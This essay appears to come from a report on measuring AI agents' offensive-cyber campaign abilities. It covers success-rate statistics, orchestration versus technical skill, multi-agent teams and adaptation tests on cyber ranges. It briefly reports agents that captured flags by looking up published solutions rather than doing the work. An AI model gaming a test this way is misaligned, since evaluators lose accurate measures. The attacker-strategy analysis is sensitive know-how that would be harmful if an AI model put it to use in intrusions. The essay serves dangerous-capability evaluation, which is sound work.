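An earlier study used milestones to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a whole task. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), tested agents that almost never finished, so repeating the whole task would have produced mostly failures. They divided tasks into milestones, estimated the agent's chance of passing each one with the earlier ones already done, and multiplied the chances. A hypothetical agent that passes each of five milestones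 half the time has an estimated 3 percent chance of finishing. A tester would need about a hundred full runs to see three completions at that rate.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Axel Højmark and colleagues found that this method made the estimates less variable but too low on many realistic tasks, because its assumptions restrict what counts as a solution. The estimate for a campaign could be too low when an agent skips a milestone, or when runs that go well early also tend to go well later. Phuong and colleagues also tried having an expert choose the best of several actions the agent proposed, then adjusting the score for the help. Højmark and colleagues found that this underestimated the agents even more.

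Those agents are long out of date, and for current ones on The Last Ones, the tester can count completions directly. Starting an agent from a prepared milestone is still a good way to find out whether it could do the later steps. But multiplying milestone scores tends to give too low an estimate, and in a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating is worse than overestimating, so the product shouldn't be used to rule out a danger.

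### Cost and time

When every run succeeds, completion rate can't distinguish two agents, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin.

The time an agent takes limits how long defenders have to notice an intrusion. Both median times would fit between Friday evening and Monday morning. But run time also depends on how quickly the developer's computers produce text and how often the agent has to wait for a tool, so a slow run when those computers are busy is not evidence of a less capable agent.

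Cost is easiest to misread when some runs fail, because the tester pays for the failures too. If a run costs c dollars on average and succeeds with probability p, each success costs about c/p dollars. At $100 per run and a 30 percent success rate (invented figures), a completed campaign costs about $333. A tester could buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but the extra runs won't help if the cheaper model has no chance of getting past a certain step.

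### Time horizons

A time horizon summarizes a model's performance on many tasks in one number. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. METR, a research nonprofit, popularized the measure with tests of software work, and AISI applies it to cybersecurity. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at narrow cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

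To get such a number, the tester gives every task a human time, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve of success against time. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses the chosen reliability. The horizon depends heavily on that choice. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 (an invented slope), the horizon at 50 percent is about five times the horizon at 80 percent. The same model could then have a horizon of 80 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 16 minutes at 80 percent.

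AISI mainly uses the measure to track progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above AISI's trend for cyber tasks.

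AISI can't measure how far the horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend, because both models can complete its longest narrow tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, and completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

AISI says that its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the limit partly to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons are therefore useful for showing how quickly capabilities are changing, but not as an upper limit on what an agent could do. Part of the measured growth may also come from models needing fewer tokens for work they could already do. In the June study, newer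 models used fewer output tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, and they also solved more of the hard ones.

The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

A more basic limitation for measuring coordination is that a time horizon records how long a task is, and a long task need not be a campaign. An expert might spend twelve hours analyzing one program without having to choose between routes or react to anyone. AISI left its ranges out of its horizon estimates because it had only two at the time. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a 20-hour range in 6 of 10 runs, but this doesn't establish a 60 percent horizon of 20 hours, because the result is for one network and a different 20-hour campaign could be much easier or harder.

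### What ten or twelve runs can show

Ten runs are few enough for luck to matter a great deal. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The usual textbook formula works badly with so few runs. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, as if no uncertainty were left. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed success rate p in n runs, its two ends are

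(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For AISI's ranges, it gives the following:

| Range | Model | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
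| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap widely. If both had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more completions in either direction would occur about 37 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). These results alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. Only the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which strengthens the evidence.

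A tester would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. At $85 per run, all 84 runs would cost around $7,100, which is small compared with the cost of building a range for months. The time and computers needed to host so many copies of the network may be the larger obstacle.

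The missing run on Zero Energy matters little, because counting it as a failure would still give GPT-6 Astra 11 of 12, with an interval of 65 to 99 percent. The tester should still report it, because leaving out crashed runs can hide failures that the agent caused. How to interpret "never" for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the number of attempts. No successes in 3 runs would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 56 percent, and no successes in 12 with a rate as high as 24 percent.

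These intervals cover only variation between runs on the same network. Twelve more runs on Zero Energy would narrow GPT-6.2 Astra's interval but would not show how it would do on a different hardened network. To learn that, a tester needs more ranges, even if each gets fewer runs.

### One success or success every time

An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

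1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. Researchers often write these measures as pass@k and pass^k. The table below shows how far apart they are for the observed rates on The Last Ones and for 76 percent, the lower end of GPT-6.2 Astra's interval on Zero Energy.

| True success rate | At least once in 3 | All 3 | At least once in 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 3% | 97% | under 0.001% |
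| 60% | 94% | 22% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 76% | 99% | 44% | over 99.9% | 6% |

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints are almost equally dangerous when measured by whether they succeed at least once in ten attempts. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave doubt about whether an agent would succeed every time, because its true success rate could still be 76 percent, and at that rate it would rarely complete ten campaigns without a failure.

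When a tester has made n runs with c successes, inserting c/n into these formulas gives a biased estimate. A better method is to calculate the chances for k runs drawn at random from those n. With 3 successes in 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 85/120, or 71 percent, rather than the 66 percent obtained by inserting c/n. Only one set consists entirely of successes, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 0.8 percent rather than 2.7 percent.

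Scoring rules that guard against flukes can cause problems for the same reason. The June study counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which is sensible for measuring progress. But an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail this test about 74 percent of the time, even though it has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A tester looking for danger should also report single successes, after checking the log for cheating or outside help.

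One success is enough when failed attempts do the attacker little harm. A criminal who tries the same method on thirty companies needs it to work on only one of them. The same is true of someone searching for an unknown flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, where no defender can see the failed attempts. Reliability matters more when the attacker has only one chance, as with a stolen login that the victim will cancel at the first alarm. It also matters more when several campaigns must all succeed together, or when a novice relies on the agent and can't tell a failed run from a successful one.

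The formula for at least one success also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of succeeding, regardless of how earlier attempts went. A 30 percent success rate could mean that an agent has a 30 percent chance against every network, or that it always beats 30 percent of networks and never beats the rest. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on a network succeeds would be 97 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second. Repeated runs on a single range can't show which case is closer to the truth for other networks.

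Detection changes the calculation further. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the victim, who then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success (p), and each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of being detected and ending the campaign (d, an invented figure), the agent's chance of eventual success is 46 percent. With no detection, that chance would approach 100 percent as the agent kept trying. The Last Ones has no penalty for alerts, so its results can be used to estimate p but not d.

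## Separating orchestration from technical skill

An agent that completes a campaign must have enough of every ability the campaign requires, but the result doesn't show which ability made the difference. One agent might plan badly and still succeed because it can break into almost any machine it tries. Another might have ordinary technical skills and succeed because it picks the easiest route and remembers what it has already found. Failures are also ambiguous. If an agent coordinates a residents' campaign over their library and they lose the vote, the cause could be a poor timetable or a badly written petition.

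The difference matters for predicting what would make an agent more dangerous. Better attack tools would help an agent that plans well but carries out steps badly, while a human planner would help one with the opposite weakness. To find out which weakness an agent has, a tester needs to run other tests besides the campaign.

### NATO's layers of measurement

Armed forces face the same problem when they assess a headquarters, because a well-run one can lose to a much larger enemy and a badly run one can win with excellent troops. NATO's *Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment* (2002) therefore separates five levels of measurement. The right-hand column below adapts them to agents, which NATO did not discuss.

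| Level | For a headquarters | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy effectiveness | Effects on policy and society | Harm to the victims and the public |
| Force effectiveness | How well the force performs its mission | Share of runs that reach the objective |
| C2 effectiveness | What command and control contributes to the operation | Extra completions due to the agent's orchestration |
| Performance | How the system behaves internally | Time taken to notice a failed step, or accuracy of the agent's record of what it controls |
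| Dimensional parameters | Fixed properties of the equipment | Context window, speed, number of helper agents available |

Most published range results are completion rates, which belong to the force level. Orchestration is one level lower, and a tester can see its contribution only by comparing runs that differ in who orchestrated them.

NATO concludes that no single measure or method satisfactorily assesses command and control as a whole. It advises analysts to estimate the important qualities roughly rather than measure less relevant ones precisely. The number of tool calls and the length of a written plan are easy to measure, but neither shows that an agent coordinated well.

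According to the code, the aim is to measure how much command and control improves the mission, not how good the process is in itself. By that standard, an elegant plan doesn't count if the agent would have done as well without it. The code lists linking outcomes to process among the difficult problems, partly because feedback runs continuously through the whole system. This link is easier to test with agents than in a real war, because testers can run the same campaign many times and replace one part of the agent's work each time.

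The code also describes the Army Command and Control Evaluation System, which judges a command center by its plans. A good plan stays in effect as long as the staff intended and needs no changes beyond the contingencies it already contains. A tester could similarly compare an agent's first written plan with the log of its run. However, a vague plan such as "get in, find the data and take it" would score well because it never needs changing, while an agent that plans loosely and revises well would score badly. The measure is more useful for explaining a completion rate than as a separate score.

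### Four ways to run the same campaign

A tester can separate orchestration from technical skill by running the same agent under four conditions. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Condition | What the agent has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps alone | Carry out one step at a time, each from a correct starting state | 95% per step |
| Whole campaign | Plan and carry out everything, knowing only the objective and the limits | 25% |
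| Plan supplied | Carry out a plan that the tester knows to work | 60% |
| Execution supplied | Decide what to do next, while a reliable program or a human expert does it and reports the result | 40% |

The campaign has eight steps. If success at each step is independent of the others, an agent with these skills should complete 0.95^8, or 66 percent, of campaigns, but it completes only 25 percent. Giving the agent a plan raises this to 60 percent, close to the prediction. When the agent makes the decisions and someone else carries out every step properly, the rate rises only to 40 percent, so the agent's decisions still lead to failure in most runs. Both results suggest that most of the shortfall comes from orchestration. The remaining gap, between 60 and 66 percent, probably arises because each step starts from whatever the agent's earlier steps left behind.

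A different agent might also score 95 percent per step and 25 percent on the whole campaign, but score 30 percent with the plan supplied and 85 percent with execution supplied. This agent usually chooses the right next step. It can carry out each step from a clean start, but often fails to do so mid-campaign. Because the two agents have the same per-step and whole-campaign scores, the tester needs the assisted conditions to distinguish them.

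A rough check is to multiply the two assisted rates. If a campaign needs both a sound plan and sound execution, and the two are independent, the product should be close to the whole-campaign rate. Here 0.60 × 0.40 is 24 percent, which is consistent with that rate. A whole-campaign rate well below the product would suggest that doing both jobs at once lowers the agent's performance, for instance because technical output displaces the plan from its memory. A rate well above the product would suggest that the help was poor, or that the agent's own plans suit its strengths better than the tester's plan does.

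These comparisons need more runs than most testers make. A tester needs about 30 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 25 and 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a difference between 25 and 40 percent takes about 150 runs in each condition. The prediction from single steps is uncertain too. If the tester runs each of the eight steps 20 times and the agent succeeds in 152 of the 160 attempts, the 95 percent interval for the average step's success rate is about 90 to 97 percent. The predicted completion rate could be from 45 to 81 percent.

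A supplied plan should state what each step must achieve and what to do if it fails, but not how to do it. For example, the plan can include "get the support of a sponsoring councillor", but a finished letter to the councillor would be technical help. AgentCyberRange's highest level of help mixes planning with technical help, so when an agent does better with it, evaluators can't tell whether the agent's problem was planning or technical skill.

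When a human expert carries out the agent's instructions, the expert may help too much, for example by quietly correcting a foolish instruction and so doing some of the agent's planning. The expert should follow instructions literally and report only what the agent would have seen if it had done the work itself. Even then, this condition will slightly overstate the agent's planning ability, because a short, tidy report is easier to use than raw output.

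### When the steps depend on each other

The 66 percent prediction assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If two failures never occur in the same run, the eight 5 percent chances of failure add up to 40 percent, and the agent completes 60 percent of campaigns. If failures always occur together, it completes 95 percent. An agent that kept its 95 percent success rate at every step would therefore complete between 60 and 95 percent of campaigns, so dependence between failures can't explain an actual rate of 25 percent. The agent must have done worse on the steps during campaigns than when it was tested on them separately, or never attempted some of them.

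Dependence between steps can also hide a coordination problem. As an invented example, suppose a tester runs eight-step campaigns on many versions of a network. The agent passes every step on 90 percent of the versions and passes each step half the time on the rest. It averages 95 percent per step, and its technical skill should let it complete about 90 percent of campaigns. If it completes only 66 percent, it loses about a quarter of all campaigns to poor coordination. Multiplying the average step rates would hide this loss, because the result is also 66 percent. The tester can avoid this mistake by multiplying the step rates for each version separately and then averaging the results.

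Earlier steps also affect later ones through what the agent leaves behind, such as a half-finished change to a server or a wrong entry in its notes. To measure this, the tester can save a copy of the network at each milestone of a full run, then start a fresh agent from that copy with a short, accurate summary. If the fresh agent succeeds where the original failed, the problem was probably the original's plan or cluttered history. If the fresh agent also fails, the problem is more likely damage to the network from earlier steps.

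### Atomic and scenario scores

Nobody appears to have published results for all four conditions on a current model. The closest results come from Irregular, which tests models on both atomic tasks and the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributed the limits on autonomous attacks partly to coordination and partly to remaining gaps in atomic skill.

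Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex describes a "Composition Gap" between having individual skills and combining them into a whole operation. The model did well on two of the three kinds of atomic task, which test individual skills, but solved none of the scenarios, which test whole operations. Irregular attributes this to unreliable sequencing and adaptation rather than a lack of techniques, and adds that a different scaffold might change the result. The table compares this model with two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, using figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* for the later two.

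| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | none solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Failures at individual steps could explain GPT-5.2-Codex's scores without any coordination problem. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success at each step would complete an eight-step campaign 17 percent of the time and a 16-step one 3 percent of the time, even if it coordinated perfectly. Irregular's description of how the runs failed is better evidence about the model's coordination than its score of zero.

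Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's much higher scenario score may not mean that it coordinates better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that improves from 85 to 100 percent on one kind of step raises its chance of completing five such steps in a row from 44 to 100 percent. That is about the same proportional gain as from 27 to 59 percent. Small differences in the atomic scores considerably change this result. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a score of 91 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on vulnerability research and exploitation. Starting from 91 percent, the chance of completing the same five steps would rise only from 62 to 100 percent, so better coordination could explain more of the gain in scenario score.

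GPT-6 Astra's own shortfall is more informative. It averaged a 100 percent success rate in two of the atomic categories but failed 41 percent of its scenario attempts. Weak evasion could explain this if the scenarios depend heavily on staying hidden, but it can't have been the only obstacle, because the scenario score more than doubled between the two models while evasion hardly changed. Poor coordination plausibly explains some of the remaining failures. The scenarios may also contain steps harder than the atomic tasks, since Irregular's atomic tasks are not the steps of its scenarios. Testing those steps separately would show whether they are harder.

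A fairer comparison would use models with equal skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on bounded tasks. GLM-5.2 solved atomic tasks that required several steps and a change of approach, but none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, on which the other three models did better. It often completed the early stages of an attack and then failed to build on them. Irregular concludes that the main gap is in sustained execution over long chains of dependent steps.

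This is the best evidence so far that agents with similar skills can differ in coordination, but it is still weak. Irregular also found GLM-5.2 less reliable, and gives no success rates for it. Lower reliability at each step could compound over a long chain and produce the same result without any difference in coordination. Testing GLM-5.2 with a good plan supplied would help to explain the difference. If it still failed, unreliable execution would be the more likely cause.

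### Incalmo: supplying the execution

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the execution-supplied condition in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at each. In one setup, the model wrote its own low-level commands. In the other, called Incalmo, it chose from five high-level actions, such as moving to another machine, and conventional software carried them out.

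With high-level actions, the model reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 when it wrote commands. A network counted if any of five attempts succeeded, which is a lenient standard, but with high-level actions all five succeeded in 28 networks. The choice of model mattered less than the setup. On a subset of ten networks, ten different models using Incalmo each succeeded in six to nine. Some small models did better with Incalmo than larger ones did without it.

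Incalmo also helped with orchestration, since it kept a record of the network for the model and could suggest possible routes. The gain from using it therefore doesn't by itself show that the models could plan but not execute. When Singer and colleagues removed access to both services, the models succeeded in one to five fewer of the ten networks, so the services helped but don't account for most of the gain.

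The researchers also kept the services and replaced the five high-level actions with 19 ready-made low-level ones. No model succeeded in any of the ten networks. The software already handled each small action, so the models' problem was probably combining them. A tester would count this as a failure of execution if the line between planning and execution is drawn at the level of "move to another machine", but as a failure of orchestration if it is drawn at single commands. The report of a four-condition test should therefore state what counts as one step.

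The logs of the runs without Incalmo show both kinds of failure. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of what the agent attempted was irrelevant to the objective, and it carried out 6 to 41 percent of its tasks incorrectly. Incalmo's menu of five useful actions removes many opportunities to do something irrelevant, but some planning problems remained. In some runs, the model stopped after reaching one target, although Incalmo could have shown it routes to others.

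When AI models replaced the conventional software for all five actions, the system failed in all three networks tested. These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, on networks without defenders. Later models completed The Last Ones with simple scaffolds, so an execution layer like Incalmo's would probably help them less.

### Orchestration and general ability

Irregular's results are some evidence that orchestration is simply general ability, because GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios and in two of the three atomic categories. Incalmo's results also suggest that a wide range of models can plan an intrusion once the actions are simple enough.

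GLM-5.2 is a possible counterexample, because its performance on bounded tasks didn't carry over to scenarios. Irregular's description of SOLVE+ states that planning and orchestration can improve independently of other cyber capabilities, but the scores above can't confirm this. A better test would compare several models' loss from orchestration with their scores on long tasks outside cybersecurity. Even if those scores predicted the loss, testers would need the assisted conditions to learn how much orchestration limits a particular agent in a particular campaign.

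### Directing other agents

So far the agent has worked alone, but orchestration also includes directing other agents. They can be useful in an intrusion because several agents can search different parts of a network at once. But they have to share what they find, and one agent's mistake can mislead the rest.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Every setup had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In centralized teams, one agent assigned and checked the others' work. Decentralized teams discussed the task, and hybrid teams had a leader but also some direct discussion between agents.

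Teams did best on financial analysis, where the work divides easily. Centralized teams scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents. Teams did worst on a Minecraft planning test, where every kind of team scored lower than a single agent. Single agents scored 56.8 percent on that test, and independent teams scored 17.0 percent. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralized team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the materials, although neither job needed its own agent.

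Results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. At web browsing, decentralized teams did 9.2 percent better than single agents, while independent teams did 35 percent worse. In software engineering, all teams did slightly worse than single agents. Across the six benchmarks, extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. On a range such as Zero Energy, where one agent completes every run, extra agents can at most save time or money.

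Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, and not the increase in wrong answers. For final answers, the researchers divide a team's failure rate by a single agent's and get roughly 1.1 to 1.3. This ratio varies by task. Calculated from the scores above, it was about 1.9 for independent teams on the planning test and under 0.6 for centralized teams on financial analysis.

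The matched budget is fair for comparing teams, but it causes some of the loss because each member gets less compute than a single agent would. A well-funded attacker could give every member a full budget. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it identified the best setup for 87 percent of the held-out combinations, so the model is better for choosing a team structure than for predicting a score.

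*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Each agent used the least text in teams of about eight and more as teams grew beyond that, while total use rose throughout. Text use measures efficiency, so this result doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications, and the best number for an intrusion could be quite different.

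Kim and colleagues chose the team structure in their study, but a test of orchestration should leave that choice to the agent. The tester could prepare two campaigns, one with many similar targets and one with a single long chain of steps, and let the agent start helpers in both. A good orchestrator would use helpers freely in the first and sparingly in the second. The tester should compare the agent's results with helpers to its results alone, once with the same total token budget for both and once with a larger budget for the team.

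NATO's code also suggests a way to find out why a team failed. It lists measures of how well team members understand their task on average, how closely they agree, how much the best-informed member knows, and what nobody understands. A tester could pause a run, ask each helper for the objective and the current state of the network, and compare the answers with the log. The team has a communication problem if one helper knows the correct answer and the rest don't, but better communication won't help if none of them know it.

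### Tests in military planning staffs

Military tests of AI in planning staffs are close to the execution-supplied condition, because the model helps to plan and people or a game carry out the decisions. They isolate the model's planning less well, though, because people also do much of the planning. Few such tests exist so far. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimate that about 2 percent of studies that benchmark AI models concern defense, and that most of those deal with cyberattacks or biosecurity. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. They also want evaluators to treat a model like a junior staff officer and check whether it can interpret a commander's intent.

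Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, evaluated two planning aids for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in 2024. One identified groups with an interest in an issue and how they might react. The other proposed decisive conditions, the circumstances a campaign must bring about to reach its goal. Two former military planners used them to plan the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. After observing and interviewing the planners, the researchers concluded that people and AI together produced richer and more relevant work than either could alone.

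The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The planners belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario, and researchers imitated some of the unfinished software. Turner and colleagues say they expected only a low level of evidence and did not impose tight controls. They measured whether the planners found the output useful, not whether the resulting plan would have worked. Some of the proposed conditions seemed irrelevant, and the planners spent extra time working out where those conditions had come from.

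*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports a less encouraging case from a US Army War College game in July 2025. A team asked an AI system based on GPT-4o for a plan and adopted its first suggestion, which ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw about half an hour into the game, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. An agent in the plan-supplied condition might also follow a flawed plan from an apparently reliable source, so the tester should carry out the plan successfully before giving it to the agent.

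In another exercise that month, students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI by its nature can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission by a model from 2024 can't support such a general claim, especially as the students also overlooked Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

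A more informative study would randomly assign comparable groups of planners to work with or without AI on a scenario none of them had seen. The AI would also plan alone. The same umpires would then play out every plan without knowing who had written it. Comparing the two human groups would show how much the AI helps planners. The plans the AI wrote alone would give a better idea of how well it can orchestrate a campaign when people carry out the steps.

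## Testing adaptation when the situation changes

On a static range, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Nobody repairs the machines or replaces the passwords, so a route that worked in one run will work in the next, and an agent may finish by following a familiar sequence. In the experiments for *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 hidden flags on a commercial training network, but the researchers discovered that the team had looked up published solutions and could verify only 14 flags as its own work. The published steps still worked because the network had not changed since they were written.

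A static range can still surprise an agent that starts out knowing little. The residents trying to save their library might learn halfway through that a petition needs 500 signatures. They would have to revise their plan, but the rule existed all along, and better research would have revealed it. Adaptation means coping with a change that research would not have revealed, such as the council raising the requirement to 1,000 after the residents have collected 600 signatures.

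### Agility in command and control

Military researchers call a closely related ability agility. In *Empirical Agility*, Hayes (2014) traces the idea to talks between the United States and Britain and to a 2003 book, *Power to the Edge*, and reports finding almost no quantitative research on it before two NATO groups began studying it. One of them, SAS-085, defined agility as the capability to cause, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances successfully. This is broader than adaptation because it includes causing changes. It also covers taking advantage of favorable changes. For example, if the developer's main ally on the council resigns, residents who keep to their old plan miss an opportunity.

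Alberts (2014), in *Agility Quotient (AQ)*, argues that success alone is not evidence of agility. A change big enough to alter the outcome has to come first. The organization must then keep its performance acceptable or improve it, and must have some ability that could explain the result. Alberts measures agility in three steps: list the missions and circumstances an organization might face, judge whether it could succeed in each, and add up the results to get an overall probability of success. For an agent, a tester can replace the judgments with measured success rates:

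agility = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the success rate under the first set of circumstances, w₁ is the weight the tester gives it, and all the weights add up to 1.

Alberts warns that although a low score on such a test reveals a problem, a high score doesn't prove adequate agility, because the test covers very few of the possible future stresses. Designers also tend to choose either the most likely situations or the most stressful ones they can imagine, and their preconceptions limit both choices. Alberts therefore proposes supplementing scenarios with an "agility quotient", which would predict success from underlying traits, as an IQ score does. The paper leaves the model behind that score to later work, so scenarios are the practical option for now.

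### Running matched pairs

To find out what a change does to an agent, the tester needs runs that differ only in whether the change happened:

1. Run the agent until it reaches a chosen milestone.
2. Save a copy of the network along with the agent's history and notes.
3. Start two continuations from that copy, and make the change at the beginning of one of them.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with new runs.

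Continuing the same saved run twice, once with the change and once without, makes the comparison fairer because any early luck affects both continuations. If the scaffold can't restore an agent's history, the tester can run whole campaigns and choose at random which ones get the change, but will probably need more runs. A milestone is a better trigger for the change than a clock, because a fast agent might pass the affected stage before a timed change arrives. However, the result then applies only to runs that reach the milestone. Someone also has to complete the changed version before the test to confirm that it can still be done.

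The tester can choose from several kinds of change, which the library campaign illustrates:

| Change | In the library campaign | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A route closes | The council stops accepting petitions | Find another way to force a debate |
| Information proves false | A councillor listed as undecided has promised to vote for the sale | Drop the false belief and whatever rests on it |
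| The objective is revised | The residents decide to save the children's section first | Keep the useful work and reorder the rest |
| Resources shrink | Half the volunteers leave | Cut the least useful efforts |
| A defender responds | The developer offers the town a smaller library | Expect further responses to each move |

Alberts lists six abilities behind agility. Two of them are flexibility, which matters when one way of doing something fails, and versatility, which matters when the same organization has to serve a new purpose. A tester who only blocks some of the agent's methods would learn little about its versatility. A harmless change, such as an irrelevant machine going offline, is also worth including, because an agent that abandons a good plan over it would do well on tests where every change matters and badly in real campaigns.

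The tester should record how long the agent takes to notice the change, counting its actions from the first result in which the change was visible. The agent may acknowledge the change in the log and then carry on as before, so the tester should separately record when it stops working on the old plan. A couple of retries are sensible, because a failed connection may be a glitch, but thirty are not. The tester can judge the new plan separately from the agent's technical skill by having a reliable program or a human expert carry it out, as in the execution-supplied condition of the previous section. The tester should also measure how much of its success rate the agent keeps after the change.

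### When success falls from 60 to 40 percent

Suppose a tester runs 50 pairs in which the agent's main route closes. The agent succeeds in 30 of the unchanged continuations and 20 of the changed ones (all the figures in this example are invented). The share of success it retains is

0.40 / 0.60 = 67 percent

This ratio does not show how capable the agent is. An agent whose success rate falls from 90 to 60 percent and one whose rate falls from 15 to 10 percent both retain 67 percent of their original rate, but the first is far more dangerous. The tester should publish the success rates before and after the change alongside the ratio.

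It also does not show that the agent adapted badly, because the remaining route may simply be harder. To check, the tester can run a fresh agent on the changed network, as in the previous section, since a fresh agent doesn't have to notice the change or give up an old plan. If it succeeds 42 percent of the time, the harder route explains nearly all of the loss. If it succeeds 58 percent of the time, the original agent probably lost most of the 20 points by noticing the change late or sticking to its old plan. Starting with a clean history may itself improve performance, so the tester should also run a fresh agent on the unchanged copy.

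Even with 50 runs on each side, the ratio is imprecise. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 44 to 100 percent, and with only ten runs on each side it would be about 27 to 166 percent. Pairing the runs can help, depending on how the outcomes match within pairs. If the change turned ten successes into failures and no failures into successes, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.2 percent of the time. If it turned 15 successes into failures and five failures into successes, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 4 percent of the time.

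A single average across several changes can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time after a route closes, 50 percent after false information, 45 percent after a new objective, 40 percent after losing resources and 10 percent against a defender. With equal weights, Alberts's sum is 40 percent. If the tester expects a defender to respond in half of all campaigns and divides the other half equally among the other changes, it is 29 percent. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the weights. The 10 percent success rate against a defender is probably the most useful result.

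### AI defenders

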